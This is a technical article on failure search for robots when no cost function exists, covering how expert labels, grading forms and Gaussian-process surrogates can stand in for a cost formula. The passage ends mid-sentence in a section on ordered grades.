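# Using expert judgement to define and find robot failures when no cost function exists

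## Failure search and the need for expert judgement

Failure search means automatically choosing test conditions to find those in which a robot fails. Engineers also call it falsification, since a single failing run refutes the claim that the robot always behaves as it should. Most methods rely on a cost function, a formula that uses the recording of a run to compute how badly it went. Such a formula is easy to write for a drone that must not hit a wall. For an arm that has to clear a hospital bedside table carefully, engineers may have no formula they trust, but an experienced nurse could tell a bad run from a good one by watching. The nurse's recorded judgement, called a label, can then replace the formula.

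### How the search works

A scenario is one test condition, described by a list of numbers x such as object position, speed or lighting. The tester sets up x, the robot runs, the run is judged, and an algorithm uses the verdicts so far to pick the next x. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of this loop. Each run yields a safety metric, with larger values meaning less safe behaviour, and a scenario counts as a failure if its average metric reaches a threshold the user sets. The search ends when the test budget runs out. For driving, the metric is time-to-collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or course. A scenario has three numbers for the paper's four-legged robot, 19 for a simulated arm that grasps and lifts objects, and 384 for the driving task.

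The algorithm treats the robot as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain why many testers settle for this in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Formal verification, which proves properties from a mathematical model of the system, has to consider every possible execution and generally can't handle large neural networks. Black-box testing works on almost any system, but a finite number of runs without a failure does not prove that no failure exists.

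Suppose, for example, that a robot arm carries a full cup of water across a table at speed x, scaled so that 0 is the slowest setting and 1 the fastest. An expert watches each run and judges whether the arm carried the cup carelessly. Suppose the expert would call every run above 0.8 careless and every slower run acceptable. The algorithm does not know this at first and has to learn it from a handful of runs.

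Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks within safety validation, the wider field to which failure search belongs. Falsification in the narrow sense asks for any failing scenario, so one careless run at x = 0.95 completes it. Most-likely failure analysis brings in the operational distribution p(x), which describes how often each scenario occurs in real use, and looks for the failing scenario with the highest p(x). If the arm seldom moves fast, the answer is a speed just above 0.8, which probably interests the arm's owner more than 0.95 does. Failure probability estimation asks how often the robot will fail in use:

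$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\text{the run at } x \text{ fails}\}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise, and the formula averages it over scenarios, weighted by how often they occur in use. If 2% of real trips exceed 0.8, the failure probability is 0.02. This is the figure that matters for certification and the hardest of the three to obtain. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that their way of estimating it also gives the other two answers, because it requires a map of where the failures lie.

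### What a cost function contributes

Without guidance, a tester can only draw scenarios at random. If one scenario in ten thousand fails, finding each failure takes about ten thousand runs. A cost function turns the search into an optimisation problem, because it also scores runs that did not fail. For collision avoidance, the usual cost function is the miss distance, the gap between two vehicles at their closest approach.

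For more complicated requirements, engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and compute how far a run stayed from breaking it. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Each moment is scored by the larger of two margins (horizontal separation minus 500 and vertical separation minus 100), and the flight's score is the lowest of these values. If the lowest value occurs when the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 160 vertically, the flight scores 60 and passes. If it occurs at 450 and 80, the flight scores −20 and violates the rule. The score has known defects, including that the quantity with the larger numbers tends to dominate it, but an optimiser can use it to determine which of two safe flights came closer to breaking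 the rule.

Current falsification tools work largely in this way. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which every requirement is a temporal-logic formula. One entrant, ATheNA, lets engineers add their own scoring formula. For the requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds, the engineers' formula favours high throttle and low braking. For two of the gear-change requirements, it replaces the automatic score entirely. In these cases human knowledge guides the search, but the temporal-logic formula still determines whether the requirement has been violated.

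Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, put the cost function to a different use. An optimiser that chases the worst failure tends to return many versions of the same one, so they draw a varied sample of failures instead, from the distribution

$$p_{\text{failure}}(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-[J^* - J(x)]_+}$$

Here J(x) is the cost of the run (higher is worse), J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure, and ∝ means "proportional to". The prior likelihood, p(x), keeps the sample close to scenarios that occur in practice. The exponential reduces the weight of runs that fall short of the threshold. In the simplest version, the bracket is the shortfall, or zero if there is none. With J* = 10, a run with a cost of 10 or more has a weight of 1, a cost of 9 gives about 0.37, and a cost of 7 gives about 0.05. RADIUM uses a smoothed bracket, the exponential linear unit, so the weight continues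 to rise slightly beyond the threshold.

Near misses therefore get some weight, and the sampler can move from them towards failures. One variant of RADIUM also uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change of x raises the logarithm of the distribution fastest. It steps that way, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the step by comparing the two scenarios' weights. Gradients require a simulator that the software can differentiate from end to end. Where Dawson and colleagues had one, gradients led to robot controllers with up to ten times lower cost, in up to half as many iterations. The benefit was less consistent for robots that steer by camera, where objects that hide one another make the gradients unreliable. The gradient-free variant also did well there, but it still needs J for every comparison. RADIUM's test problems all have costs that a simulator can measure, such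 as whether a hiding robot escapes the searchers' sensors or whether the voltages in a power grid leave their permitted range.

### What goes missing without one

If the expert's yes or no replaces J, the verdict for the cup is "acceptable" below 0.8 and "careless" from 0.8 up. This function is flat except for the jump, so it has no useful gradient. It also doesn't rank severity. A placid run at 0.1 and a barely tolerable one at 0.79 get the same label, so near misses cannot guide the search. Moss and colleagues note that some established methods for finding rare failures, such as the cross-entropy method, narrow the search in stages using a real-valued output and a threshold, so they cannot work effectively on a system that returns only pass or fail.

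Their own case study shows that a yes-or-no verdict can still be automatic. It tests a neural network that detects runways for an aircraft on approach. Each scenario consists of a glide slope angle and a distance, and the output is whether the network missed the runway. The tester can repeat that check as often as the simulator allows. When a person has to give the verdict, the tester also loses this ability, which is probably the biggest loss. ATheNA's search may use up to 1,500 iterations on one requirement, and an expert who needed two minutes per run would take 50 hours to judge that many.

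### The test oracle problem

Software engineers have dealt for decades with tests that have no clear verdict. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test run was correct. It can be a formula, a program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available. In those cases, a person must judge the run, drawing on expectations and norms that nobody has written down.

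The problem is worse for robots, because reaching the goal is only part of doing the task well. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that take instructions in ordinary language, such as "pick the apple". The usual oracle checks whether the robot holds the apple at the end, so an arm that dropped the apple twice and knocked over a glass on the way still passes. Engineers could write a check for every step, but as *MANGO* (2026) notes, that takes substantial effort and expertise, and objects and constraints change from one task to the next.

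Adding more terms to the formula may never make it complete. Carrying the cup at a speed of 0.7 is fine over a bare table but careless over an open laptop or next to a toddler, and the list of such circumstances has no natural end. Qualities also conflict. A very slow arm spills nothing but keeps a thirsty person waiting, so the formula needs a number for how many seconds of delay are as bad as one spilled drop. Two engineers may agree on almost every run they watch and still have no grounds for choosing that number. *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing* (Chia, Kang and Timperley, 2025) lists safety, efficiency and reliability among the criteria that a robot's oracle has to cover at once.

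A formula can also miss failures that nobody foresaw. One that measures only spilled water gives a perfect score to an arm that carries the cup without spilling but with one finger of its gripper in the water. An expert would object on seeing this, even if they had never thought of it before. Simulators have a similar limitation. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that RADIUM cannot predict failures that its simulator does not model, such as a loose cable.

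A formula may correctly determine whether a run failed but not explain why. *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning* (Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and builds its failure model from expert feedback instead. In the examples on its project page, an arm fails to push a block in one case because of its joint limits and in another because of its training data, and a car's object detector fails because of bad lighting, large distance or both. A count of failed pushes would not distinguish the two arm failures, even though better demonstrations can fix a gap in the training data but not a joint limit.

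### The case for writing a formula anyway

An approximate formula is still useful. It takes very little computation to evaluate, it returns the same answer for the same recording every time, and anyone can read it and see what it ignores. Corso and colleagues say that natural language and human preferences are highly expressive ways to state a safety property, but report that engineers often prefer formal languages, which reduce ambiguity and allow fast computation. The falsification competition depends on these properties. Teams run their tools on their own machines and submit inputs they say break a requirement, and one organiser then checks every submission against the formula. The organiser could not do this if the requirement were an expert's judgement of what is "careless" and the expert were no longer available.

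Experts are also fallible. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes human evaluation of robot behaviour as slow, subjective and prone to error. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the common assumption that a software system has a single true oracle unreasonable, since one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. Experiments can measure how far human verdicts on safety agree with computed ones.

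Valle and colleagues try to detect failures without a formula for success or an expert. They compare pairs of runs. If "pick the apple" becomes "grab the apple", the arm should follow roughly the same path, and if the apple moves, the path should change to match. Five such relations, applied to 9,320 pairs of runs, exposed several kinds of failure, including some in robots that had completed the task. Somebody must still decide how large a difference between paths is tolerable. The method can also miss carelessness, because an arm that is careless in the same way every time satisfies the relation between "pick" and "grab".

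The strongest argument against relying on an approximate formula is that its errors mislead the search. A search algorithm looks for extreme costs, and some are extreme only because the formula is wrong. If the formula penalises hard braking, the search will turn up runs in which the arm stopped abruptly to avoid hurting someone's hand. Such false alarms are a nuisance, but a person who reviews the results will catch them. The finger in the water is worse because its low cost steers the search away from it, so no reviewer sees it. It therefore seems sensible to write the formula where it captures most of what matters, as it does for collisions, and to reserve the expert's time for what it leaves out.

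The expert's time is scarce, so each label must also help predict the labels of other runs. A surrogate model is a statistical model that takes little compute, predicts the label of an untested scenario, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. An acquisition rule is a formula that picks the next test by scoring candidate scenarios, here from the surrogate's predictions. Suppose the expert has accepted a run at a speed of 0.3 and called one at 0.95 careless. The surrogate then predicts a probability of carelessness that rises smoothly between the two speeds, so the search again has a slope to follow and a rough way to rank scenarios. The acquisition rule might choose 0.6 for the next run, because the prediction is least certain there.

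## What experts are asked to judge

The surrogate can learn only what the expert's labels contain. After watching the arm carry the cup, an expert might mark the run as a pass or a fail, grade it, score each kind of fault separately, or say whether it went better than another run. An expert supervising the robot live can also take over the controls, and the takeover can serve as a label.

### Pass or fail

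Pass-or-fail labels take the least effort and identify the failures that the search is meant to find. But each label provides at most one bit of information, when passes and failures are equally likely, and only about 0.08 bits on average if one run in a hundred fails.

An experiment in *LEAF* (2026) suggests that the word "failed" leaves out useful information. AI agents that control robots got one retry after a failed attempt, with varying amounts of information about what had happened. Agents using the model Opus 5.5 recovered in 43% of cases when they knew only that the attempt had failed, and in 93% when they also knew the physical cause. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 29% and 71%. The samples were small (15 and 14 failed attempts), but the gap is wide, and an engineer repairing a robot probably benefits similarly from knowing the cause.

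The label is also ambiguous, because "pass" may mean that the robot finished the task or that it did the task acceptably. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on recordings of real robot arms. Ten experts graded each run from 1 to 10, and their average grades had a rank correlation of 0.53 with a plain success label, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is below 1 partly because a label with two values leaves most runs tied. At the dataset's failure rate of 37%, even a perfect split into better and worse runs would reach only about 0.84. The rest of the gap presumably comes from runs in which the robot reached its goal after retries, jerks or collisions.

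### Quality grades

A grade separates a near miss from a comfortable success, so it gives the search more information. It also takes more thought from each expert, and usually several experts' time. The graded runs of Liu and colleagues amount to about 12 hours of video, so ten experts needed about 120 hours in total just to watch them. The experts agreed closely, and each one's ordering had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with that of the other nine. They knew whether the robot had completed the task and had to consider this first in doubtful cases, which probably helped them agree. Grades only give an order, so the step from high to medium need not be as large as the step from medium to low, and somebody must still decide which grades count as failures.

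Grades are especially useful for runs that an automatic check has already passed. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each model attempted four tasks in simulation, with 500 scenes per task: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it in a container, and putting it on top of something. The automatic check used only the objects' positions. To pass the pick-up task, the arm had to lift the object 2 cm for five consecutive video frames, so it could drop the object afterwards and still pass.

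Two engineers, who had finished their master's degrees two and thirteen years earlier, graded 908 passed runs as high, medium or low quality. A web page showed them the video and instruction for each run. To limit fatigue, they spread the work over 15 days and graded at most 160 runs in a session. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same grade to roughly nine runs in ten, if both used the three grades about as often as they appear in the final labels. A third expert settled the disagreements.

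| Model | Passed runs | High | Medium | Low | Passed by mistake (not among the 908) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 116 | 32 | 35 | 49 | 23 |
| π0 | 386 | 131 | 79 | 176 | 28 |
| SpatialVLA | 406 | 241 | 83 | 82 | 28 |
| All | 908 | 404 | 197 | 307 | 79 |

Of the 908 passes, 307 (34%) were of low quality. π0 and SpatialVLA passed almost equally often, but 59% of SpatialVLA's passes received a high grade, compared with 34% of π0's. The last column shows the number of further runs that passed but should not have, for instance because the object was already in its container when the test began. When OpenVLA had to put an object in or on another, these false passes outnumbered its real successes by 23 to 15.

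The engineers worked from written criteria, which the researchers had drawn up beforehand with robotics experts and illustrated with examples. For moving one object near another, a high grade required a smooth, direct approach, a grasp at the first attempt and no drops or collisions. A medium grade allowed at most one collision, one drop and two attempts at grasping. The description of a low grade included repeated collisions and more than two drops, so a run with exactly two drops fitted neither medium nor low. The criteria also covered the object's final orientation, which the automatic check did not measure. A run could get a low grade if the object ended up facing the wrong way or lying on its side, since an open bottle would have spilled.

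Valle and colleagues then examined whether computed metrics correlate with the grades. The most consistent metric measures how unevenly the tip of the arm changes its velocity. Depending on the model, its rank correlation with the grades was between 0.56 and 0.70 for picking up an object, but only between 0.07 and 0.42 for moving it near another. Some correlation was to be expected, because the grading criteria mention smoothness and hesitation. Robots that never moved also got excellent scores for smoothness. A metric of progress towards the goal was the best at separating successes from failures, yet for SpatialVLA on the "move near" task its correlation with the engineers' grades was −0.39. An engineer could use such metrics to decide which runs an expert should look at first, but they depend too much on the task to replace the grades.

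### Ratings of safety

Unlike the two engineers, who had a page of criteria, people given only a word such as "safe" must decide for themselves what it means. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues asked 50 people, 37 of them from computer science, to rate simulated driving tests from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). They compared these ratings with the out-of-bounds metric, a common automatic check under which a test fails only if the car leaves its lane, so a car can run a red light and still pass.

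Each participant first watched the car on a monitor, then through a virtual-reality headset from outside the car, and then from the driver's seat. In each view, they rated one test without obstacles and one with them. They did this in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA. In CARLA, they also rode in a car whose speed, but not steering, they could control from a keyboard.

Participants rated passing tests as safer than failing ones, with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. This shows that the difference is real but doesn't measure its size. A randomly chosen passing test has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one with probability 0.66, counting ties as half, compared with 0.5 by chance. The ratings therefore match the metric on average but differ from it on many individual tests.

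Obstacles explain some of the disagreement. A failing test without obstacles had a 0.71 probability of being rated higher than a failing test with them. For passing tests, the probability was 0.56, and the difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Under the metric, leaving the lane is the same failure whether the car rolls onto grass or into a barrier, but participants evidently considered the consequences.

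The headset made no significant difference (p = 0.16), and obstacles lowered the ratings in every view. The probability that the obstacle-free test was rated higher was 0.66 on the monitor, 0.65 with the headset from outside and 0.71 from the driver's seat. Participants felt safer when they could control the speed (0.60, p = 0.013). Birchler and colleagues also conclude that obstacles caused more discomfort when participants had this control, but their figures hardly support this, since the effect of obstacles was 0.63 with control and 0.64 without. The results on view and control need some caution because participants always saw the monitor first and got the keyboard late, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. The statistical test also treats the many ratings from one person as independent, so the p-values are only rough.

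The participants' comments show that they understood the question differently. After a drive without obstacles, one participant rated the car as safe because they would not have been in danger, although its wheels had been in the grass and they would have felt anxious. Another called the car very unsafe for leaving the road, and added that obstacles would have made it worse. The first participant was judging what had happened, while the second was judging what could have happened. An expert watching the cup has to choose between the same two readings when the arm swings it quickly over a laptop and spills nothing. Written criteria can specify in one sentence which reading to use.

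### A score for each failure mode

A grade does not show why a run failed. Parashar and colleagues therefore have the expert score each run on several failure modes, which are groups of failures with the same kind of cause. The expert can then record that bad lighting and distance both contributed to a missed detection, rather than having to assign the failure to a single category.

Counting failures by mode can also reveal differences between robots. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes six control programs trained on identical data to handle a bowl. One missed the bowl nine times when approaching it, while three never did.

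To provide this detail, the expert must answer several questions per run and know the robot well enough to diagnose it. The diagnosis may still be wrong. For example, if the gripper grips the cup too low and water spills at the next corner, the expert may blame the speed. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) sorts failures into ten categories, each marking where a failure becomes visible, which may be several steps after the decision that caused it. The study applies its labelling rules in a fixed order and uses the first that fits, which keeps the labels consistent but hides any second cause.

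Experts can write the list of failure modes in advance, or engineers can build one from past failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses AI models to explain recorded failures and group the explanations. It compares the results with experts' lists for kitchen tasks, but no large set of expert annotations was available for driving or indoor navigation. Either kind of list may be incomplete, so the expert needs an "other" option with room for a description.

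### A preference between two runs

Many people find it easier to say which of two runs was better than to decide whether a run deserves a 6 or a 7. But the expert has to watch two runs to give one answer, and 20 runs make 190 pairs. Ranking a small batch is more efficient, since putting five runs in order compares all ten pairs among them.

Liu and colleagues used such rankings to improve a formula that combined task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and time. An optimiser adjusted the weights until the formula ranked the runs as nearly as possible in the experts' order. On new runs, the formula's rank correlation with the average expert grade was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the same measurements with weights set by hand. With this method, experts don't have to say how many seconds of delay are as bad as one spilled drop, because that number can be worked out from their rankings.

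A preference between two runs doesn't show whether either is acceptable. If the arm spills a little water in one run and a lot in another, the expert will prefer the first, but both may be failures. Liu and colleagues needed the mean and spread of the experts' grades to place their formula's scores on the 1–10 scale. Similarly, a statistical model can turn preferences into scores, but a failure search still needs some pass-or-fail labels or grades to find the threshold for failure. The expert may also have no preference between a fast, jerky run and a slow, smooth one. Allowing "no clear difference" as an answer avoids recording a guess as a judgement.

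### Interventions as labels

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, the takeover suggests that the run was going wrong, and its timing suggests when. This label takes no extra work if somebody is supervising anyway. But constant watching is tiring, and Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) tried to reduce it in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*. Their program learned to tell a simulated arm's behaviour from an expert's. It stopped the arm after a stretch of behaviour unlike the expert's, initially 20 time steps (two seconds), and asked the expert whether the arm was about to fail. If the expert said no, the program lengthened the required stretch by one time step. If the expert had to take over without a warning, it shortened the stretch by three, because the researchers considered a missed failure worse than a false alarm.

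An expert who steps in never finds out whether the robot would have recovered. To measure how well the program predicted failures, Ablett and colleagues had to let the arm finish 200 runs without interruption. The same problem affects later work such as *ValueFormer* (2026), which describes a failure detector trained on data from 134 runs with 333 takeovers. With manual annotations alone, the detector flagged 35% of mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding takeover labels raised this to 95% at the same rate of false alarms. But the takeovers also defined what counted as a mistake in the test, so the result measures the detector's agreement with the operator, not with an independent definition of failure.

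The eight operators in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, perhaps because they were impatient rather than because they saw danger. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as depending partly on what the person expects the robot to do next and how much effort intervening takes.

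A run without a takeover is not necessarily a pass, either. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that many interventions came very late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) allows for distracted experts who respond only to critical errors or not at all. And if people feel safer when they have some control, as they did in the driving study, a supervisor with a stop button may tolerate behaviour they would reject on video. It seems best to treat a takeover as a reason to review the run and ask the supervisor why they stepped in.

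### Invalid tests

Some runs should get none of these labels because the test itself was at fault. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) studied an autopilot that must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. It always failed when the pilot pointed the nose steeply down and gave almost no throttle for the first 300 seconds. No autopilot could be expected to climb under these conditions, so the failure doesn't show a fault in the autopilot.

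The researchers generated many tests, derived simple rules describing inputs that always led to failure, and checked the rules instead of the individual runs, which takes less of an expert's time. For a system that manages network traffic, an engineer with more than 25 years of experience had only seven rules to review. He confirmed that all seven described an overloaded network, and said that one was a rule he could not have formulated himself. For the autopilot, the researchers used the aircraft's handbook to confirm that 47 of 56 rules described spurious failures. The other nine remained undecided and might have pointed to real faults.

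Suppose an expert has to label an invalid run "pass" or "fail". A "fail" makes the surrogate predict more failures nearby, so the acquisition rule may use scarce tests there. A "pass" makes the surrogate predict that the region is safe, although nobody has properly tested the robot in it. The 79 mistaken passes in the study by Valle and colleagues would have had this effect. A separate "invalid test" answer lets engineers keep such runs out of the surrogate's data. They should still record them because a failure on invalid input may show that the system needs a safeguard against operator errors or faulty sensors, as Jodat and colleagues point out.

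An expert could also choose "invalid" to excuse an embarrassing failure, so the expert should have to give a reason. The nine undecided rules are a reason to add another option, "cannot tell". It also helps to separate unrealistic scenarios from technical faults, because the tester handles them differently. If the simulator crashed, the tester can repeat the same scenario, but if the cup was already at its destination, the tester has to change how the search generates scenarios. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* has a separate category for simulator and machine faults and checks for them before looking for errors in the robot's program.

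### A labelling form for the cup

For the cup, the expert could watch every run from the same camera angle, with the table and any people nearby in view, and fill in the form below. If the answer to question 1 is anything other than "yes", the expert gives a reason and skips questions 2 to 4.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Was this a valid test? | Yes; no, unrealistic scenario; no, technical fault; cannot tell |
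| 2. How carefully did the arm carry the cup? | **Good:** no faults. **Acceptable:** one minor fault, such as a pause or a light bump. **Careless:** two or more minor faults, or any serious one, such as a spill, a finger in the water or a movement that could easily have caused harm |
| 3. How much did each of these contribute to any fault: speed, route, grip, delay, other (describe)? | 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) or 2 (mainly) for each |
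| 4. How did this run compare with the last valid one? | More careful; less careful; no clear difference |
| 5. If you were supervising live, did you take over? | No; yes (give the time and the reason) |

A run graded "careless" counts as a failure. The three grades cover any number of minor faults, and the wording of the last one includes possible harm, even if none occurred. If the arm carries the cup over an open laptop at a speed of 0.7 without spilling, the expert would mark the test valid and the run careless, with a 2 for route and perhaps a 1 for speed.

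## Turning labels into a probability of failure

A completed form describes a single run, so predicting the labels of runs nobody has watched requires an assumption about how scenarios relate. The usual assumption is that similar scenarios tend to get similar labels, and a Gaussian process expresses this mathematically.

### Gaussian processes

Suppose for the moment that the expert gives each run a severity z, which is positive for bad runs and negative for good ones. Before any labels arrive, a Gaussian process treats the severities at any set of scenarios as draws from a joint normal distribution. Two functions define it. The mean function m(x) gives the expected severity at x and is usually zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the severities at two scenarios, so it determines how much a label at x′ reveals about x. The kernel that Moss and colleagues use decays exponentially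 with distance:

$$k(x,x') = v\,e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$$

Here v is the variance of the severity before any tests, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly a label's influence fades with distance. With v = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the severities at cup speeds of 0.7 and 0.8 have a covariance of 0.82, while those at 0.7 and 0.2 have a covariance of 0.37.

After n tests with severities **z**, the severity at a new scenario x again has a normal distribution. If the mean function is zero, its posterior mean and posterior variance are

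$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{z}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The matrix K holds the covariances between the tested scenarios, and the vector **k** holds the covariances between x and each tested scenario. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed severities, usually with the largest weights on nearby tests. The inverse of K prevents double counting, so two tests at almost the same speed count for little more than one. The variance starts at v and drops as tests accumulate near x. It doesn't depend on **z**, so a test reduces it by the same amount regardless of the expert's verdict.

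These formulas treat every severity as exact. If the tester runs the same speed twice, K has two identical rows and no inverse. The standard fix is to add a noise variance to the diagonal of K, which allows repeated tests to have different severities.

The length scale ℓ matters a great deal when there are few labels. If ℓ is too large, one careless run makes the surrogate predict carelessness at almost every speed. If it is too small, a label has almost no effect on predictions at nearby speeds. Moss and colleagues fixed both ℓ and the standard deviation √v at about 0.90. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) choose the settings that make the observed labels most probable, and describe a version with a separate length scale for each number in x. That version can show that speed matters and lighting hardly does, but a dozen labels are rarely enough to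 estimate several length scales. It is probably better to start with an engineer's guess at how much the speed must change to make a real difference.

### Why pass-or-fail labels need a link function

Pass-or-fail labels do not fit these formulas directly. With 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, the posterior mean can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It also returns to 0 far from any test, which would mean a pass even though nothing nearby has been tested.

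A link function solves both problems by converting an unobserved severity, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. The logistic link is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probit link is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both map a severity of zero to a probability of one half, so a model with a zero mean function gives untested regions a failure probability near one half. Where failures are rare, this is much too high for most scenarios, and a negative mean function would be a better starting point.

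Moss and colleagues apply the logistic link in reverse. They replace a pass by a small number ε and a failure by 1 − ε, because the logits of exactly 0 and 1 are infinite. They then convert each of these values φ into a severity, fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the severities, and convert its mean back:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{\varphi_i}{1-\varphi_i}, \qquad \hat p(x) = \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-s\mu(x)}} - \varepsilon\right)$$

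The last step stretches the range [ε, 1 − ε] back to [0, 1]. The steepness s divides the severities before the fit and multiplies the mean after it. If the mean function is zero, s therefore cancels out of the predicted probability and only changes how much the standard deviation σ counts relative to the mean.

### The cup after two labels

Suppose the expert has accepted a run at a speed of 0.2 and called one at 0.8 careless. Take v = 1, ℓ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and s = 1. The two labels become severities of −2.197 and 2.197, the logits of 0.1 and 0.9. The covariance between the two speeds is e^(−0.6/0.5) = 0.301. Because the severities are equal and opposite, multiplying by the inverse of K divides them by 1 − 0.301, which gives weights of −3.144 and 3.144.

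At a speed of 0.7, the covariance is 0.368 with the accepted run and 0.819 with the careless one. The mean logit is therefore 3.144 × (0.819 − 0.368) ≈ 1.42. The variance is 1 − 0.686 = 0.314, so the standard deviation is 0.56. The logistic function turns 1.42 into 0.805, and rescaling gives (0.805 − 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 0.88.

| Speed | Mean logit | Standard deviation | Failure probability, logit construction | Failure probability, probit classifier |
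|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The failure boundary, where the predicted probability is one half, lies midway between the two tests. The expert's real limit is 0.8, so the prediction at 0.7 is wrong. That error is understandable after only two labels, but the model's confidence is harder to justify. At 0.7, a logit of zero is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the model gives only about a 0.6% chance that 0.7 is on the passing side. If the expert then accepts a run at 0.7, the boundary jumps to 0.75.

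Much of this confidence comes from ε, which the tester chooses. With ε = 0.01, the same two labels give a failure probability of 0.96 at 0.7, and zero is 5.3 standard deviations away. Adding noise to the diagonal of K lowers the confidence. With a noise variance of 0.5 and the original ε, the probability drops to 0.74.

The last row has a different fault. The predicted probability of failure is lower at full speed than at 0.8, although carrying a cup faster should not be safer. The kernel depends only on the distance between speeds, so the model does not include the assumption that higher speeds are riskier.

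### Classification with approximate inference

The other approach models the label itself. In probit classification, the expert calls a run at x careless with probability Φ(f(x)), where f is the unobserved severity and has a Gaussian process prior. A "careless" label makes high severities more plausible without fixing any particular value. But the posterior of f is no longer normal and generally has no simple formula, so the software has to approximate it.

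*Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) used the logistic link and Laplace's approximation, which finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. Expectation propagation instead adjusts the normal distribution one label at a time, so that its mean and variance match the effect of each label. *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen) found expectation propagation more accurate than Laplace's method, with results close to those of a much slower sampling method. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) recommends it in almost every case unless computing time is very limited, which won't be a problem with a few hundred expert labels.

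Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, apply probit classification to people's yes-or-no answers about whether they perceived a sight or sound. They use a third approximation, variational inference. Once any of these methods has produced a mean μ and variance σ² for the severity, the predicted probability is

$$\hat p(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2(x)}}\right)$$

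Greater uncertainty about the severity therefore pulls the prediction towards one half.

With only two labels, the probit probabilities have an exact formula, which gives the last column of the table. At 0.7 the classifier predicts 0.58 instead of 0.88, because it treats "careless" as one outcome that could have gone the other way, while the logit construction treats it as an exact measurement of 2.2. Even at 0.8, where the expert has just called a run careless, the classifier gives only a 63% chance that another run would get the same label. Raising v makes the classifier treat labels as more reliable, but the prediction at 0.7 approaches only 0.73 as v grows without limit.

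The logit construction is fast and simple, and its confidence is less of a problem with the 999 automatic tests that Moss and colleagues ran on their runway detector. The classifier seems safer when the labels are a few dozen verdicts from a person who might change their mind.

### Ordered grades

The form for the cup asks for one of three grades. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, extend the probit link to ordered grades with cutpoints, thresholds that divide the severity scale into sections. With cutpoints b₁ and b₂ and noise τ in the expert's judgement, a run of severity f gets the middle grade with probability

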